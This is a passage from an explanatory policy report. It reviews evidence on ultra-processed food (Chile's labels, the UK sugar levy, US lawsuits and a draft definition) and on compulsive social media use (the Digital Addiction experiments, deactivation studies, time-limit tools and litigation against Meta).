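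Another objection is that there is little evidence of withdrawal or tolerance (the need for ever larger amounts). In *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* (2026), Gearhardt and colleagues point out that the US Surgeon General's 1988 report called cigarettes addictive without requiring marked withdrawal or tolerance, and that experts once classed cocaine as merely habit-forming because it did not cause the classic physical symptoms of withdrawal. Their critics cited Hall's trial, but it was not designed to look for withdrawal, and it excluded people with eating disorders. Gearhardt discloses advising law firms on ultra-processed food, sometimes for pay.

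In the UPDATE trial, people had fewer savoury cravings after eight weeks on minimally processed food than after eight weeks on the ultra-processed diet. This is weak evidence that giving up ultra-processed food doesn't cause lasting withdrawal. But a difficult first week could have passed by then, and the people who found the change hardest may have dropped out.

Animal studies do not settle whether ultra-processed food is addictive. In the interview with Brownell, Gearhardt says that animals offered a choice between a sweet taste and cocaine pick the sweet taste about 80% of the time, but pick nicotine over cocaine only about 20% of the time. This shows that sweetness is highly rewarding, but an animal can prefer one reward to another without being addicted to it.

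Some people clearly have a serious self-control problem with food. It is less clear how much the food itself causes this problem, and a trial of people who score high on the Yale Food Addiction Scale would be more informative than another trial of healthy volunteers. Gearhardt and colleagues say that ultra-processed food does harm whether or not it is addictive. Whether it is addictive matters more in court, where San Francisco's city attorney has accused several food companies of knowingly marketing addictive products.

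## Food labels, taxes and lawsuits: what changed

Governments can regulate ultra-processed food without settling whether it is addictive. Chile and Britain targeted sugar, salt, fat and calories, which are easy to measure, and researchers then tracked what companies sold and what people bought. American cities and patients have sued instead, which requires them to prove much more.

### Chile's black octagons

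Since mid-2016, Chile has required packaged food to carry a black octagon on the front for each limit it exceeds on sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. The law covers only products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. Schools can't sell or promote anything with an octagon, and companies can't market it to children. In 2018 the government also banned daytime television advertising for these products.

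The limits became stricter in three steps, which *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* and Kanter, Reyes and colleagues (2018), in *The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law*, set out. These are the limits for solid food, per 100 g:

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |
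| Saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |

A breakfast cereal with 18 g of sugar had no sugar label in 2016 but needed one in 2018, unless its maker changed the recipe.

After the first phase of Chile's labelling law, households bought 24% fewer calories, 27% less sugar and 37% less sodium from labelled products, according to *A snapshot of cancer in Chile II*. These figures exaggerate the change in what people ate. If a company cuts a cereal's sugar from 23 g to 22 g, the cereal loses its sugar label, and the remaining 22 g can drop out of the count. People can also switch to unlabelled foods, which the figures leave out.

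Total purchases are more informative than purchases of labelled products alone. *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling, marketing, and sales in schools* (Taillie et al., 2021) compared total purchases with what earlier trends predicted. People bought about 49 fewer calories a day from labelled products but 33 more from unlabelled ones, for a net fall of 16 calories, or 3.5%. Total sugar fell by about 10% and total sodium by about 5%. Chile introduced the law everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected region to compare.

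Companies also changed their recipes. In categories such as drinks and breakfast cereals, the share of products above the sugar limit fell from 80% to 60%. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* attributes the fall in purchases to both new recipes and different choices by shoppers. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, found that many products ended up just under a limit. They also found that shoppers moved from labelled to unlabelled products of the same kind, mostly when the label corrected a mistaken belief that a product was healthy. Shoppers learn little from a warning on a chocolate bar because they already know it is unhealthy.

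There is much less evidence about body weight. Under a rule of thumb Kevin Hall and others published in 2011, an adult who permanently eats 16 fewer calories a day will eventually weigh about 0.7 kg less, with most of the loss coming within three years. That assumes people don't make up the calories elsewhere, such as in restaurants, which the purchase data don't cover. The final limits also took effect less than a year before the pandemic, when childhood obesity in Chile rose. A small benefit from the law would be very hard to detect in national figures.

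### How Britain's levy paid companies to change recipes

Britain announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018, so companies had two years to prepare. Manufacturers and importers originally paid these rates:

- under 5 g of sugar per 100 ml: nothing
- from 5 g to just under 8 g: 18p per litre
- 8 g or more: 24p per litre

Fruit juice without added sugar and most milk-based drinks were exempt.

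Suppose a company sells a drink with 5.2 g of sugar per 100 ml. By cutting it to 4.9 g, the company removes only 3 g of sugar from each litre and saves 18p. On 10 million litres a year, that is £1.8 million. The same calculation for other recipes shows how uneven the incentive is:

| Change in sugar per 100 ml | Sugar removed per litre | Levy saved per litre | Saving per gram removed |
|---|---|---|---|
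| 5.2 g to 4.9 g | 3 g | 18p | 6p |
| 10.6 g to 7.9 g | 27 g | 6p | 0.2p |
| 10.6 g to 4.9 g | 57 g | 24p | 0.4p |
| 4.9 g to 0 g | 49 g | 0p | 0p |

A company that changes a very sugary recipe therefore has good reason to cut the sugar all the way to below 5 g, but no reason to cut further. Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, went from just over 10 g to 4.7 g. Coca-Cola kept its classic recipe at 10.6 g and paid the levy. In November 2025 the government announced that the lower threshold would fall to 4.5 g in January 2028, which gives makers of drinks like Irn-Bru a reason to cut sugar again.

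Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked drinks on supermarket websites from 2015 to 2019. By February 2019, the share of drinks with more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml was 34 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. Juices and milk drinks, which were exempt, hardly changed, so the levy was very likely responsible.

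The levy's effect on how much sugar people bought is less certain. Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues (2020), in *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, found that the sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 30% per person between 2015 and 2018, or about 4.6 g a day. But people were already switching to diet drinks, so some of that fall would have happened anyway. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, compared purchases a year after the levy began with those expected from the earlier trend. Households were buying 2.7% less sugar in soft drinks, or about 8 g a week, and 2.6% more soft drink by volume. This study covered drinks that people took home, including those exempt from the levy, so the two results measure different things. Still, the 30% figure probably greatly overstates the levy's effect.

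Rogers and others also found, in a 2023 study of English primary schools, that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points lower than earlier trends predicted, a relative fall of 8%. They found no overall fall among boys of the same age or among children aged 4 and 5. Nobody has convincingly explained why only older girls would benefit, so the result calls for some caution. A separate study found that hospital admissions to remove children's decayed teeth were about 12% lower than expected, with the largest relative fall in the youngest group. That result is easier to believe because sugar directly affects teeth.

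### The voluntary programme

Britain tried persuasion for most other sugary foods. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, asked companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contributed most to children's intake, such as cereals, yoghurts, biscuits and sweets. The average sugar content of these foods fell by 3.5%, compared with about 46% for the drinks covered by the levy over roughly the same period.

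The difference is partly technical, because a drinks company can replace sugar with water and a tiny amount of sweetener, while sugar gives a biscuit its bulk and texture. Even so, sugar fell by roughly 13% to 15% in cereals and yoghurts and barely changed in chocolate, so chemistry explains only part of the programme's shortfall.

A voluntary target also puts the first company to act at a disadvantage, because customers who dislike its new recipe can switch to a rival that has kept its old one. The levy charged the rival for keeping the old recipe.

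### Does replacing one ingredient help?

Rules that target a single ingredient encourage companies to replace it with another. In Chile, the share of products containing low-calorie sweeteners rose from about 38% to 44% after the labels appeared, according to a 2021 study. British drinks companies also relied heavily on sweeteners, and the small rise in the volume of soft drinks suggests that the new recipes were no less appealing.

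The worry is that the product stays just as easy to overeat. It is most serious for solid food. Suppose a company takes 6 g of sugar out of 100 g of biscuits. Sugar and starch both have about 4 calories per gram, and fat has about 9:

- replacing 6 g of sugar with starch: 6 × (4 − 4) = no change
- replacing 6 g of sugar with fat: 6 × (9 − 4) = 30 more calories

The company has met a 20% sugar target for a biscuit that started with 30 g, but anyone who eats the same number of biscuits gets at least as many calories as before.

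Chile's separate limits for fat and calories prevent the worst version of this. The calorie limit also acts on energy density, which feeding trials suggest is an important cause of overeating. But the limit is quite high. Chile's strictest version is 2.75 calories per gram, while the ultra-processed meals in Hall's trial averaged 1.96, excluding drinks. None of the limits applies to soft textures or eating speed.

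The evidence on drinks is more reassuring. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children a 250 ml drink every day for 18 months, either sugary or artificially sweetened. The children given the sweetened drink gained about 1 kg less, so a substitution can help even if the habit of a daily sweet drink continues. About a quarter of the children dropped out, and the trial can't rule out harm over decades. The World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners for weight control in 2023, but it relied partly on long-term surveys, in which people already gaining weight may be more likely to choose diet drinks.

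The worry is therefore well founded for biscuits and snacks but weaker for soft drinks, because manufacturers can remove most of the sugar from a drink without replacing it with anything equally fattening.

### The Martinez case

Bryce Martinez, who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease as a teenager, sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and other food companies in December 2024 for failing to warn consumers about ultra-processed food. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the complaint in August 2025. The court called the complaint "woefully deficient" (Zimmerman, 2026, *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*).

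Martinez then proposed a 437-page version that named 179 products from 11 manufacturers, eaten between 2009 and 2021. The court rejected that too, on 30 June 2026. Agneshwar and Wiesner (2026), lawyers who defend companies in product liability cases and welcome the result, explain the reasoning in *UPF Litigation Update*. The court asked whether Martinez would still have become ill if one product or one company had played no part. If all 179 products had contributed equally, each would account for about 0.6% of the total, and removing any one of them would almost certainly have changed nothing. Under this test, a diet could cause a disease without any company being liable.

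When a plaintiff can't show which company's product caused the harm, courts have sometimes divided damages among companies by market share. The Pennsylvania court held that this works only for products that are equally harmful and essentially identical, and the complaint listed dozens of different ingredients. The court accepted that Martinez might plausibly claim that ultra-processed food can, in general, raise the risk of some diseases.

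Martinez has filed a notice of appeal. In Florida, another plaintiff, Muthusami, has narrowed a similar complaint to one disease and about 80 products, but the same problem arises with 80 products as with 179. Better science would help only to a limited extent, because feeding trials can show that a diet makes people eat more, but not which brand made one person ill ten years later.

### San Francisco sues on behalf of the public

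A government can avoid part of this problem because it doesn't have to prove what made a particular person ill. On 2 December 2025 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued ten companies, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola, Nestlé USA and Mars, on behalf of the people of California. He accuses them of unfair and deceptive marketing and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means harm to the community as a whole (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). He is asking for an end to the deceptive marketing, action to reduce the harm, restitution, and penalties that would help cover health care costs.

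The city also alleges that the companies knew about the harm. It says that in April 1999 Michael Mudd, a Kraft vice-president, warned the heads of America's largest food companies that their industry was costing the country more than $100 billion a year and doing damage comparable to tobacco. If accurate, this account is good evidence that executives were warned, but not that the warning was correct.

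The law firm Arnold & Porter's *A Second Bite at the (Candied) Apple* (2025) describes cases like San Francisco's as a far greater risk to food companies than personal injury suits. The city still has to show that ultra-processed food causes disease in general, and may have to separate the companies' contribution from everything else that affects diabetes rates. Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* gives the industry's answer that companies following federal safety and labelling rules shouldn't be liable for a nuisance.

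So far the two sides have fought mainly over which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court, where their lawyer argued that the real plaintiff was the city, which would collect any penalties, and not the state (California Courts Newsroom, *California suit over ultraprocessed foods sent back to state court*, 2026). The federal court sent the case back to state court on 23 April 2026. In August, a judge refused the city's request for $83,000 to cover the cost of that dispute (O'Brien, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*, 2026).

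### A draft federal definition

The industry also objects that ultra-processed food has no agreed definition. The US government began work on one in July 2025 by asking the public for evidence, and published a draft on 2 December 2026.

The draft federal definition automatically counts any product with certified food colours or low-calorie sweeteners as ultra-processed, according to *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026). Products with preservatives or ingredients that change flavour or texture may also count. ABC News' *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026) reports exemptions for baby formula and for foods that meet the federal definition of "healthy".

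For now, the government intends its definition of ultra-processed foods only for research, and does not state in it that these foods are harmful. The public has 30 days to comment. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has said the definition could later inform front-of-package labels. Beach (2026), in *Government still in planning phase for definition of ultra-processed foods*, points out that the announcement describes only "beginning the process" of establishing a definition.

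A label or tax based on this draft American definition would push drinks companies in the opposite direction from Britain's levy. A company that replaced most of the sugar in a drink with sweetener would avoid the levy, but the drink would automatically count as ultra-processed under the draft. A drink made from water, sugar and lemon juice appears to fall outside the definition, however sweet it is.

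Kevin Klatt, a nutrition researcher and dietitian, makes a broader version of this objection in *Paracelsus Weeps* (2026). He argues that companies could remove the additives from sugary drinks, granola and packaged snacks without changing the properties known to make these products risky. Removing them might also shorten the products' shelf life. The substitution problem seen with sugar therefore applies to additives too. California's 2025 law on school food partly avoids this problem, because it counts a product as ultra-processed only if it contains certain additives and also has either a sweetener of this kind or a high level of sugar, salt or saturated fat.

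### Cost to poorer households

The industry's trade group, the Consumer Brands Association, has run a seven-figure advertising campaign about convenient, affordable and safe food, according to STAT News. Its message is somewhat persuasive because poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food and often have less time to cook.

The British levy cost shoppers little. Scarborough and colleagues found that the price of drinks in the top band rose by 7.5p a litre, about 31% of the 24p charge. A household that kept buying two litres a week would pay an extra £7.80 a year, and could avoid that by choosing a drink below the threshold. Obesity among older girls fell more in the most deprived areas, by 2.4 percentage points. If that result is right, poorer families gained the most in health.

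Broader rules could cost more. The American government's new plan for school meals, announced alongside the definition, would require more protein. According to ABC News, Diane Pratt-Heavner of the School Nutrition Association warned that this could be costly because foods such as meat, fish, eggs and dairy often need refrigeration and preparation. Suppliers may also charge more for new recipes. A tax on all ultra-processed food would also be harder to avoid than one on sugary drinks, since people can switch from sugary drinks to water for free but would still have to pay for a quick dinner.

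### Personal choice

Chile's labels restrict adults very little. They were found to work best when shoppers were mistaken, which suggests that they helped people choose what they already wanted. The levy is less neutral because, although anyone could still buy Coca-Cola's classic recipe, people who loved the old Irn-Bru lost it when the maker changed the recipe.

Bans aimed at poor people are harder to defend. By June 2026, 23 American states had restricted, or planned to restrict, the use of federal food aid to buy products such as candy and soda. These rules stop a household from using food aid to buy a soda that its neighbours can buy freely, whereas the British levy applies to both households. A judge then ruled that the federal government couldn't block the use of food aid for such purchases, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Judge rules government can't stop SNAP dollars from buying candy* (2026)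 reports.

The objection about choice also assumes that people buy what they would want on reflection. In *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) asked American households what they knew about nutrition and whether they drank more sugary drinks than they should, then compared the answers with their purchases. They estimated that the average household would buy 31% to 37% fewer sugary drinks if it knew as much as a dietitian and had no self-control problem. The estimate depends on people judging their own self-control accurately, and on dietitians differing from everyone else mainly in what they know. It also implies that people would still choose to buy about two thirds of the sugary drinks they buy now, which they could do under a modest tax but not under a ban.

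## What experiments show about compulsive social media use

The soda estimate relied on people judging their own self-control. Researchers can observe self-control more directly on a phone, because software can log every minute of use and close an app when the user reaches a limit set in advance. Economists have used such software to run social media experiments with thousands of people, which makes social media the best-studied precedent for generated feeds.

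### Planned, expected and actual use

Suppose three people each spend 90 minutes a day on social media. Before the week began, a researcher asked them how long they wanted to spend each day and how long they expected to spend:

| | Wants | Expects | Spends | Self-control problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 min | 90 min | 90 min | 0 |
| Ben | 60 min | 90 min | 90 min | 30 min |
| Carla | 60 min | 70 min | 90 min | 30 min |

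Their phones would show identical logs, but only Ben and Carla spend more time than they would choose in advance. Ben knows he will do this and might pay for a tool that cut him off after an hour. Carla expects only 10 of her 30 extra minutes, so she would value the tool less, although she needs it just as much. A researcher who compared only expected and actual use would miss Ben's problem completely.

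People don't always report their wishes accurately, so a better test lets them act on those wishes. If a limit worked perfectly, Ana would still spend 90 minutes, while Ben and Carla would spend 60. Average use would fall by 20 minutes, which is the average of the three gaps.

### Paying people to use less, and letting them set limits

In spring 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults for *Digital Addiction* (2021). Participants installed an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The team tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent a combined 153 minutes a day.

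The team offered a random quarter of participants money to use the apps less for three weeks. Each participant could earn $50 for every hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, or about $2.50 per hour avoided. During those weeks, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than people without the offer, a fall of 39%. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

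The reduction lasted after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it now increases the desire to use it later. If people had only postponed their scrolling, their use would have rebounded. Participants understood the habit well and predicted that the effect would outlast the payments. But they cut back only slightly in the three weeks between learning of the offer and its start, even though cutting back early would have made the paid period easier. This early reduction was about 12% of what the team's model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

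The team separately gave a random 60% of participants the ability to set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit mid-session. When time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then extend the limit immediately, others after two, five or 20 minutes, and the rest not at all.

Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of participants set at least one that would have restricted their earlier use. Access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks, and still reduced it by 19 minutes a day in the last week. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone like Ana would have no reason to do.

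The limits would have saved 53 minutes a day if everyone had kept to them, but people often extended them. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone, while the payments caused no measurable shift of this kind.

### How 22 minutes becomes 31% of use

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, about twice as much as the limits reduced it. The difference comes from habit. When temptation makes people scroll longer today, they also want to scroll more next month.

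In the first three weeks with limits, use fell by 24.3 minutes a day, which the team treats as the direct effect of temptation. The payments show how much carries over. A reduction of 56 minutes led to one of 19 minutes in the next period, so each extra minute now adds about 0.34 minutes in the following three weeks. In the model, it also adds 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and about 0.49 across all later periods. Those added minutes strengthen the habit too:

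- total effect of one extra minute = 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes
- long-run effect of temptation = 24.3 × 1.96 ≈ 48 minutes a day
- share of use = 48/153 ≈ 31%

The experiment therefore measured only about half of the 48 minutes, and the rest is the model's estimate. The model also predicted that the limits would save more time as people's habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely given how often people extended them. Most of the alternative assumptions the team tried gave a higher estimate.

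The experiment also measured how well people predict their own use. Participants who received neither payments nor limits underestimated their future use by 6.1 minutes a day, even though the team had just told them their recent average and offered a reward for accuracy. That is about a quarter of the 24.3 minutes that the team attributes to temptation. People therefore foresaw most of this extra use, as Ben does, and a smaller part surprised them, as it does Carla.

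These participants were not typical Americans, since fewer than 1% of the people who saw the recruitment ads clicked on them. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic. The surveys helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, so adding the feature to a phone without that help would probably have a smaller effect.

Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. Payments and limits improved survey answers about addiction and wellbeing two to three times as much among people who started with more signs of addiction or a stronger wish to cut back.

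People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. The team values the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. The brief cites estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

### What happens to wellbeing when people leave

Unlike a limit, deactivating an account stops a person's use completely. In an experiment published in 2020, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of wellbeing. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so researchers can use it to compare results from different questionnaires.

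Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest deactivation experiments so far, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for one week, so both groups knew the study was about quitting. The surveys asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

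The people who left Facebook for longer improved by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram by 0.041. These effects would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy produce an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations on similar measures. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the many other outcomes it had tested.

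People who left Facebook or Instagram mostly used other apps instead of spending the time offline. Leaving Facebook reduced time on its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9 minutes, and leaving Instagram did not measurably reduce total phone use. The experiments therefore compare Facebook and Instagram mainly with other apps. If TikTok or YouTube affects people in similar ways, the results understate the effects of giving up all these apps.

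A small average gain could come from a large effect on a few people, as with clicks on ads. The clearest sign was among women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 after leaving Instagram, but the team had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replication. Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users, which suggests that time spent is a poor way to identify who is harmed.

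Meta employees took part in the research, but Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the analysis and text. A bigger limitation is that each participant left the platform while nearly everyone they knew stayed on it.

### When people would rather everyone left

In experiments on TikTok and Instagram, Bursztyn and colleagues found that some students use platforms they wish did not exist. They first measured how much students would have to be paid to give up an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the account would be worth to students if other students left too, and finally how much students would pay, or have to be paid, for everyone to leave, themselves included.

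Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these average values for TikTok:

- access while other students stay: $55
- access when fewer students on campus use it: $39
- access for everyone on campus, according to users: −$24
- the same, including the views of non-users: −$43

The negative values mean that students would pay to have the platform switched off across campus. In an earlier version of the analysis, Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

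When the team asked these students why they used a platform they wanted to see disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out, though some mentioned addiction. Someone who stays because their friends are there may be making a sensible choice every day. A time limit would not help them much, because the problem would last as long as their friends stayed. This kind of trap also exists outside social media. In a separate survey, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands.

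The two problems can also reinforce each other. If Ben scrolls and posts for longer than he intended, his friends have more reason to log in, which strengthens their habits too. Allcott and colleagues suggest in a 2026 brief that AI-generated content may weaken this kind of dependence on other people. People might miss out on less if they left a feed that doesn't depend on their friends, but they could find it just as hard to stop watching.

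### Ranking by what users say they want

People can also be dissatisfied with what a feed shows them. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them, along with the latest posts from accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

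The ranked posts contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the ranked political posts, which made them feel worse about the other side. When the researchers reordered the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility decreased, but people may also have seen more posts from their own political side. The audit measured opinions of individual posts, so it can't show whether either feed kept people scrolling for longer than they wanted.

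Facebook now uses survey answers to help rank Reels. In January 2026 Meta explained that it asks a random sample of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict these answers from the main ranking system's predictions, such as how likely someone is to like a video. It can score videos even for people who have never answered the survey. Facebook modestly boosts videos with high scores and moves those with low scores down.

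When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a good match for someone's interests, viewers agreed in surveys only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

This probably does improve the videos. But Meta judged success mainly by retention, and says it wants to encourage people to come back more often. Users also rate the video in the survey, not the time they spent watching. If Ben loves woodworking and watches woodworking videos until two in the morning, he could truthfully give every clip a 5. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the survey may help Meta find videos with more value, but it doesn't measure the overrun.

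A survey aimed at compulsive use would ask people the next day whether they had watched for longer than they wanted. Meta would also have to keep a change that improved those answers even if it reduced visits. Its published results don't show whether it would keep such a change, because satisfaction and engagement rose together.

### Addiction or habit?

Researchers often measure social media addiction by adapting questionnaires about other addictions. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, for example, covers six features of substance addiction:

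- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** they need more of it for the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** they feel bad without it.
- **Conflict:** it interferes with work or relationships.
- **Relapse:** they try to cut down and fail.

*Digital Addiction* used a similar set of 16 questions. It found that 84% of participants often or always experienced at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% at least one sign of severe addiction. But one of the moderate signs was checking the phone immediately after waking, which more than 70% did, and many people use their phone as an alarm clock. In the same survey, 42% said they used their phone the right amount. Scales like this can show whether a person's answers improve during an experiment, but a single "yes" is a poor basis for diagnosing addiction.

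Anderson and Wood argue that people overdiagnose themselves with addiction. In their survey of Instagram users, far more people thought they were addicted than had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) describes an experiment they ran with 824 people, half of whom first reflected on their addiction to Instagram. That half then felt less in control of their use, and guiltier about it, than the other half. Calling a habit an addiction may therefore discourage people who could change it.

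Laboratory evidence also gives the critics some support. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, had 95 people choose how much effort to make for time on TikTok or Netflix. If TikTok worked like a drug, people should have been willing to work harder for it than for Netflix, relative to how much they liked each. They were about equally willing to work for both, but liked TikTok less. In a second experiment, 122 people who said they were addicted to TikTok did not work harder for it than 113 who did not. The evidence for these null results is weak, however, and a few minutes on TikTok in an experiment may not produce the pull people feel at home.

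There are good replies to the overdiagnosis argument. Anderson and Wood's participants were 44 years old on average, and teenagers may respond differently. A psychologist quoted by The Independent points out that people who regard constant checking as normal are less likely to notice that it impairs their lives, so questionnaires can also miss cases. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says that clinics see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. She adds that patients rarely arrive complaining of Instagram addiction and usually also have another problem, such as anxiety or depression.

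A habit can cause a lot of unwanted use without being an addiction, so the low rate of clinical symptoms in Anderson and Wood's survey is compatible with the estimate in *Digital Addiction* that self-control problems account for 31% of use.

Researchers could measure compulsive use better by combining several kinds of evidence, as gambling researchers do with the Problem Gambling Severity Index and account records. Phone logs correct some errors in people's memories. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, for example, people's own reports suggested that they spent much of their freed time offline, but logs in the later experiments showed most of it going to other apps. Phone logs still miss other devices, and they don't show whether an hour on Instagram was a loss or a pleasure, whereas gambling records at least show how much money people lost.

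### Which tools help people cut back

Self-set limits have the best evidence among tools people can use on their own, because *Digital Addiction* had a randomized comparison group, recorded participants' use in logs, and found an effect that lasted 12 weeks. The payments reduced use by more than twice as much while they were in place, but someone has to fund them.

Another approach is to add a short delay before an app opens. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) tested one sec, an app that makes people pause and then asks whether they still want to continue. Over six weeks, the 280 users in the study gave up on opening the target app in 36% of attempts. By the end, they were trying to open these apps 37% less often than in the first week. The users had chosen to install one sec, and the study had no comparison group, so some might have cut back anyway. The figures also count openings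 rather than time spent, and someone who opens an app less often can stay longer each time.

Turning the screen grey reduced college students' phone use by about 38 minutes a day in a short study by Holte and Ferraro (2020). In Gunschera and colleagues' second experiment, people liked TikTok much less in grey and without sound, but were about as willing to work for it as before. This suggests that some people would keep using a grey app while enjoying it less, although a laboratory task can't show how much they would use it at home.

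In an experiment by Dekker and colleagues (2024), disabling notifications for a week did not reduce how much time people spent on their phones or how often they checked them. Turning off notifications is common advice, and Anderson and Wood's work on habit gives a reason to try it, since notifications can cue people to check their phones. But for many people, boredom or waiting in a queue may be enough of a cue.

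Limits have to be strict enough to work but flexible enough that people keep using them. Apple's and Google's built-in tools let users override a limit immediately, when temptation is strongest. A delay of a few minutes might let the impulse pass without locking anyone out of an app they need. For this reason, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants different delays in their experiment, and are still analysing which worked best.

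Few people look for such tools. Only 5% of those who took the first survey in *Digital Addiction* already used an app to limit their phone use, but nearly everyone who was guided through setting limits used them. The 2026 brief therefore suggests that governments could require platforms to prompt users regularly, or to start with a default limit that users can change. According to the brief, this would probably work less well for teenagers, who may not yet have a settled view of how much social media is good for them and so may see no reason to limit it.

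## The 2026 verdict and settlement against Meta

In August 2026 Meta agreed to give teenagers' Facebook and Instagram accounts a default time limit that only a parent can lift. It agreed during a trial in which American states claimed it had designed the two apps to drive compulsive use. Five months earlier, a jury in Los Angeles had found Meta and Google negligent over similar features. Both cases relied on the argument, which courts had only recently begun to accept, that a company can be responsible for how it designs a feed even if it isn't responsible for the posts in it.

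### Why the cases were about features and not posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post. For years it defeated most lawsuits over harm from social media. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a way around it. A Snapchat filter displayed the user's speed, and the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted.

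This reasoning is harder to apply to a feed, whose features exist to deliver posts. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, ruled on the alleged defects one by one. She allowed product liability claims over poor age checks, weak parental controls and the lack of tools for users to limit their own sessions. But she held that Section 230 barred such claims over the lack of default time limits, night-time blocks or a point where the feed ends, because fixing these would mean publishing fewer posts.

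Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the cases in California's state courts, had taken a different approach a month earlier. She rejected the product liability claims but let ordinary negligence claims proceed, because a jury might find that features such as endless scrolling caused harm regardless of what the posts contained.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. brought the first of Kuhl's cases to reach a jury. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

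In March 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users about the risks, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026). It awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta owes $4.2 million of this and Google $1.8 million. Both companies have appealed.

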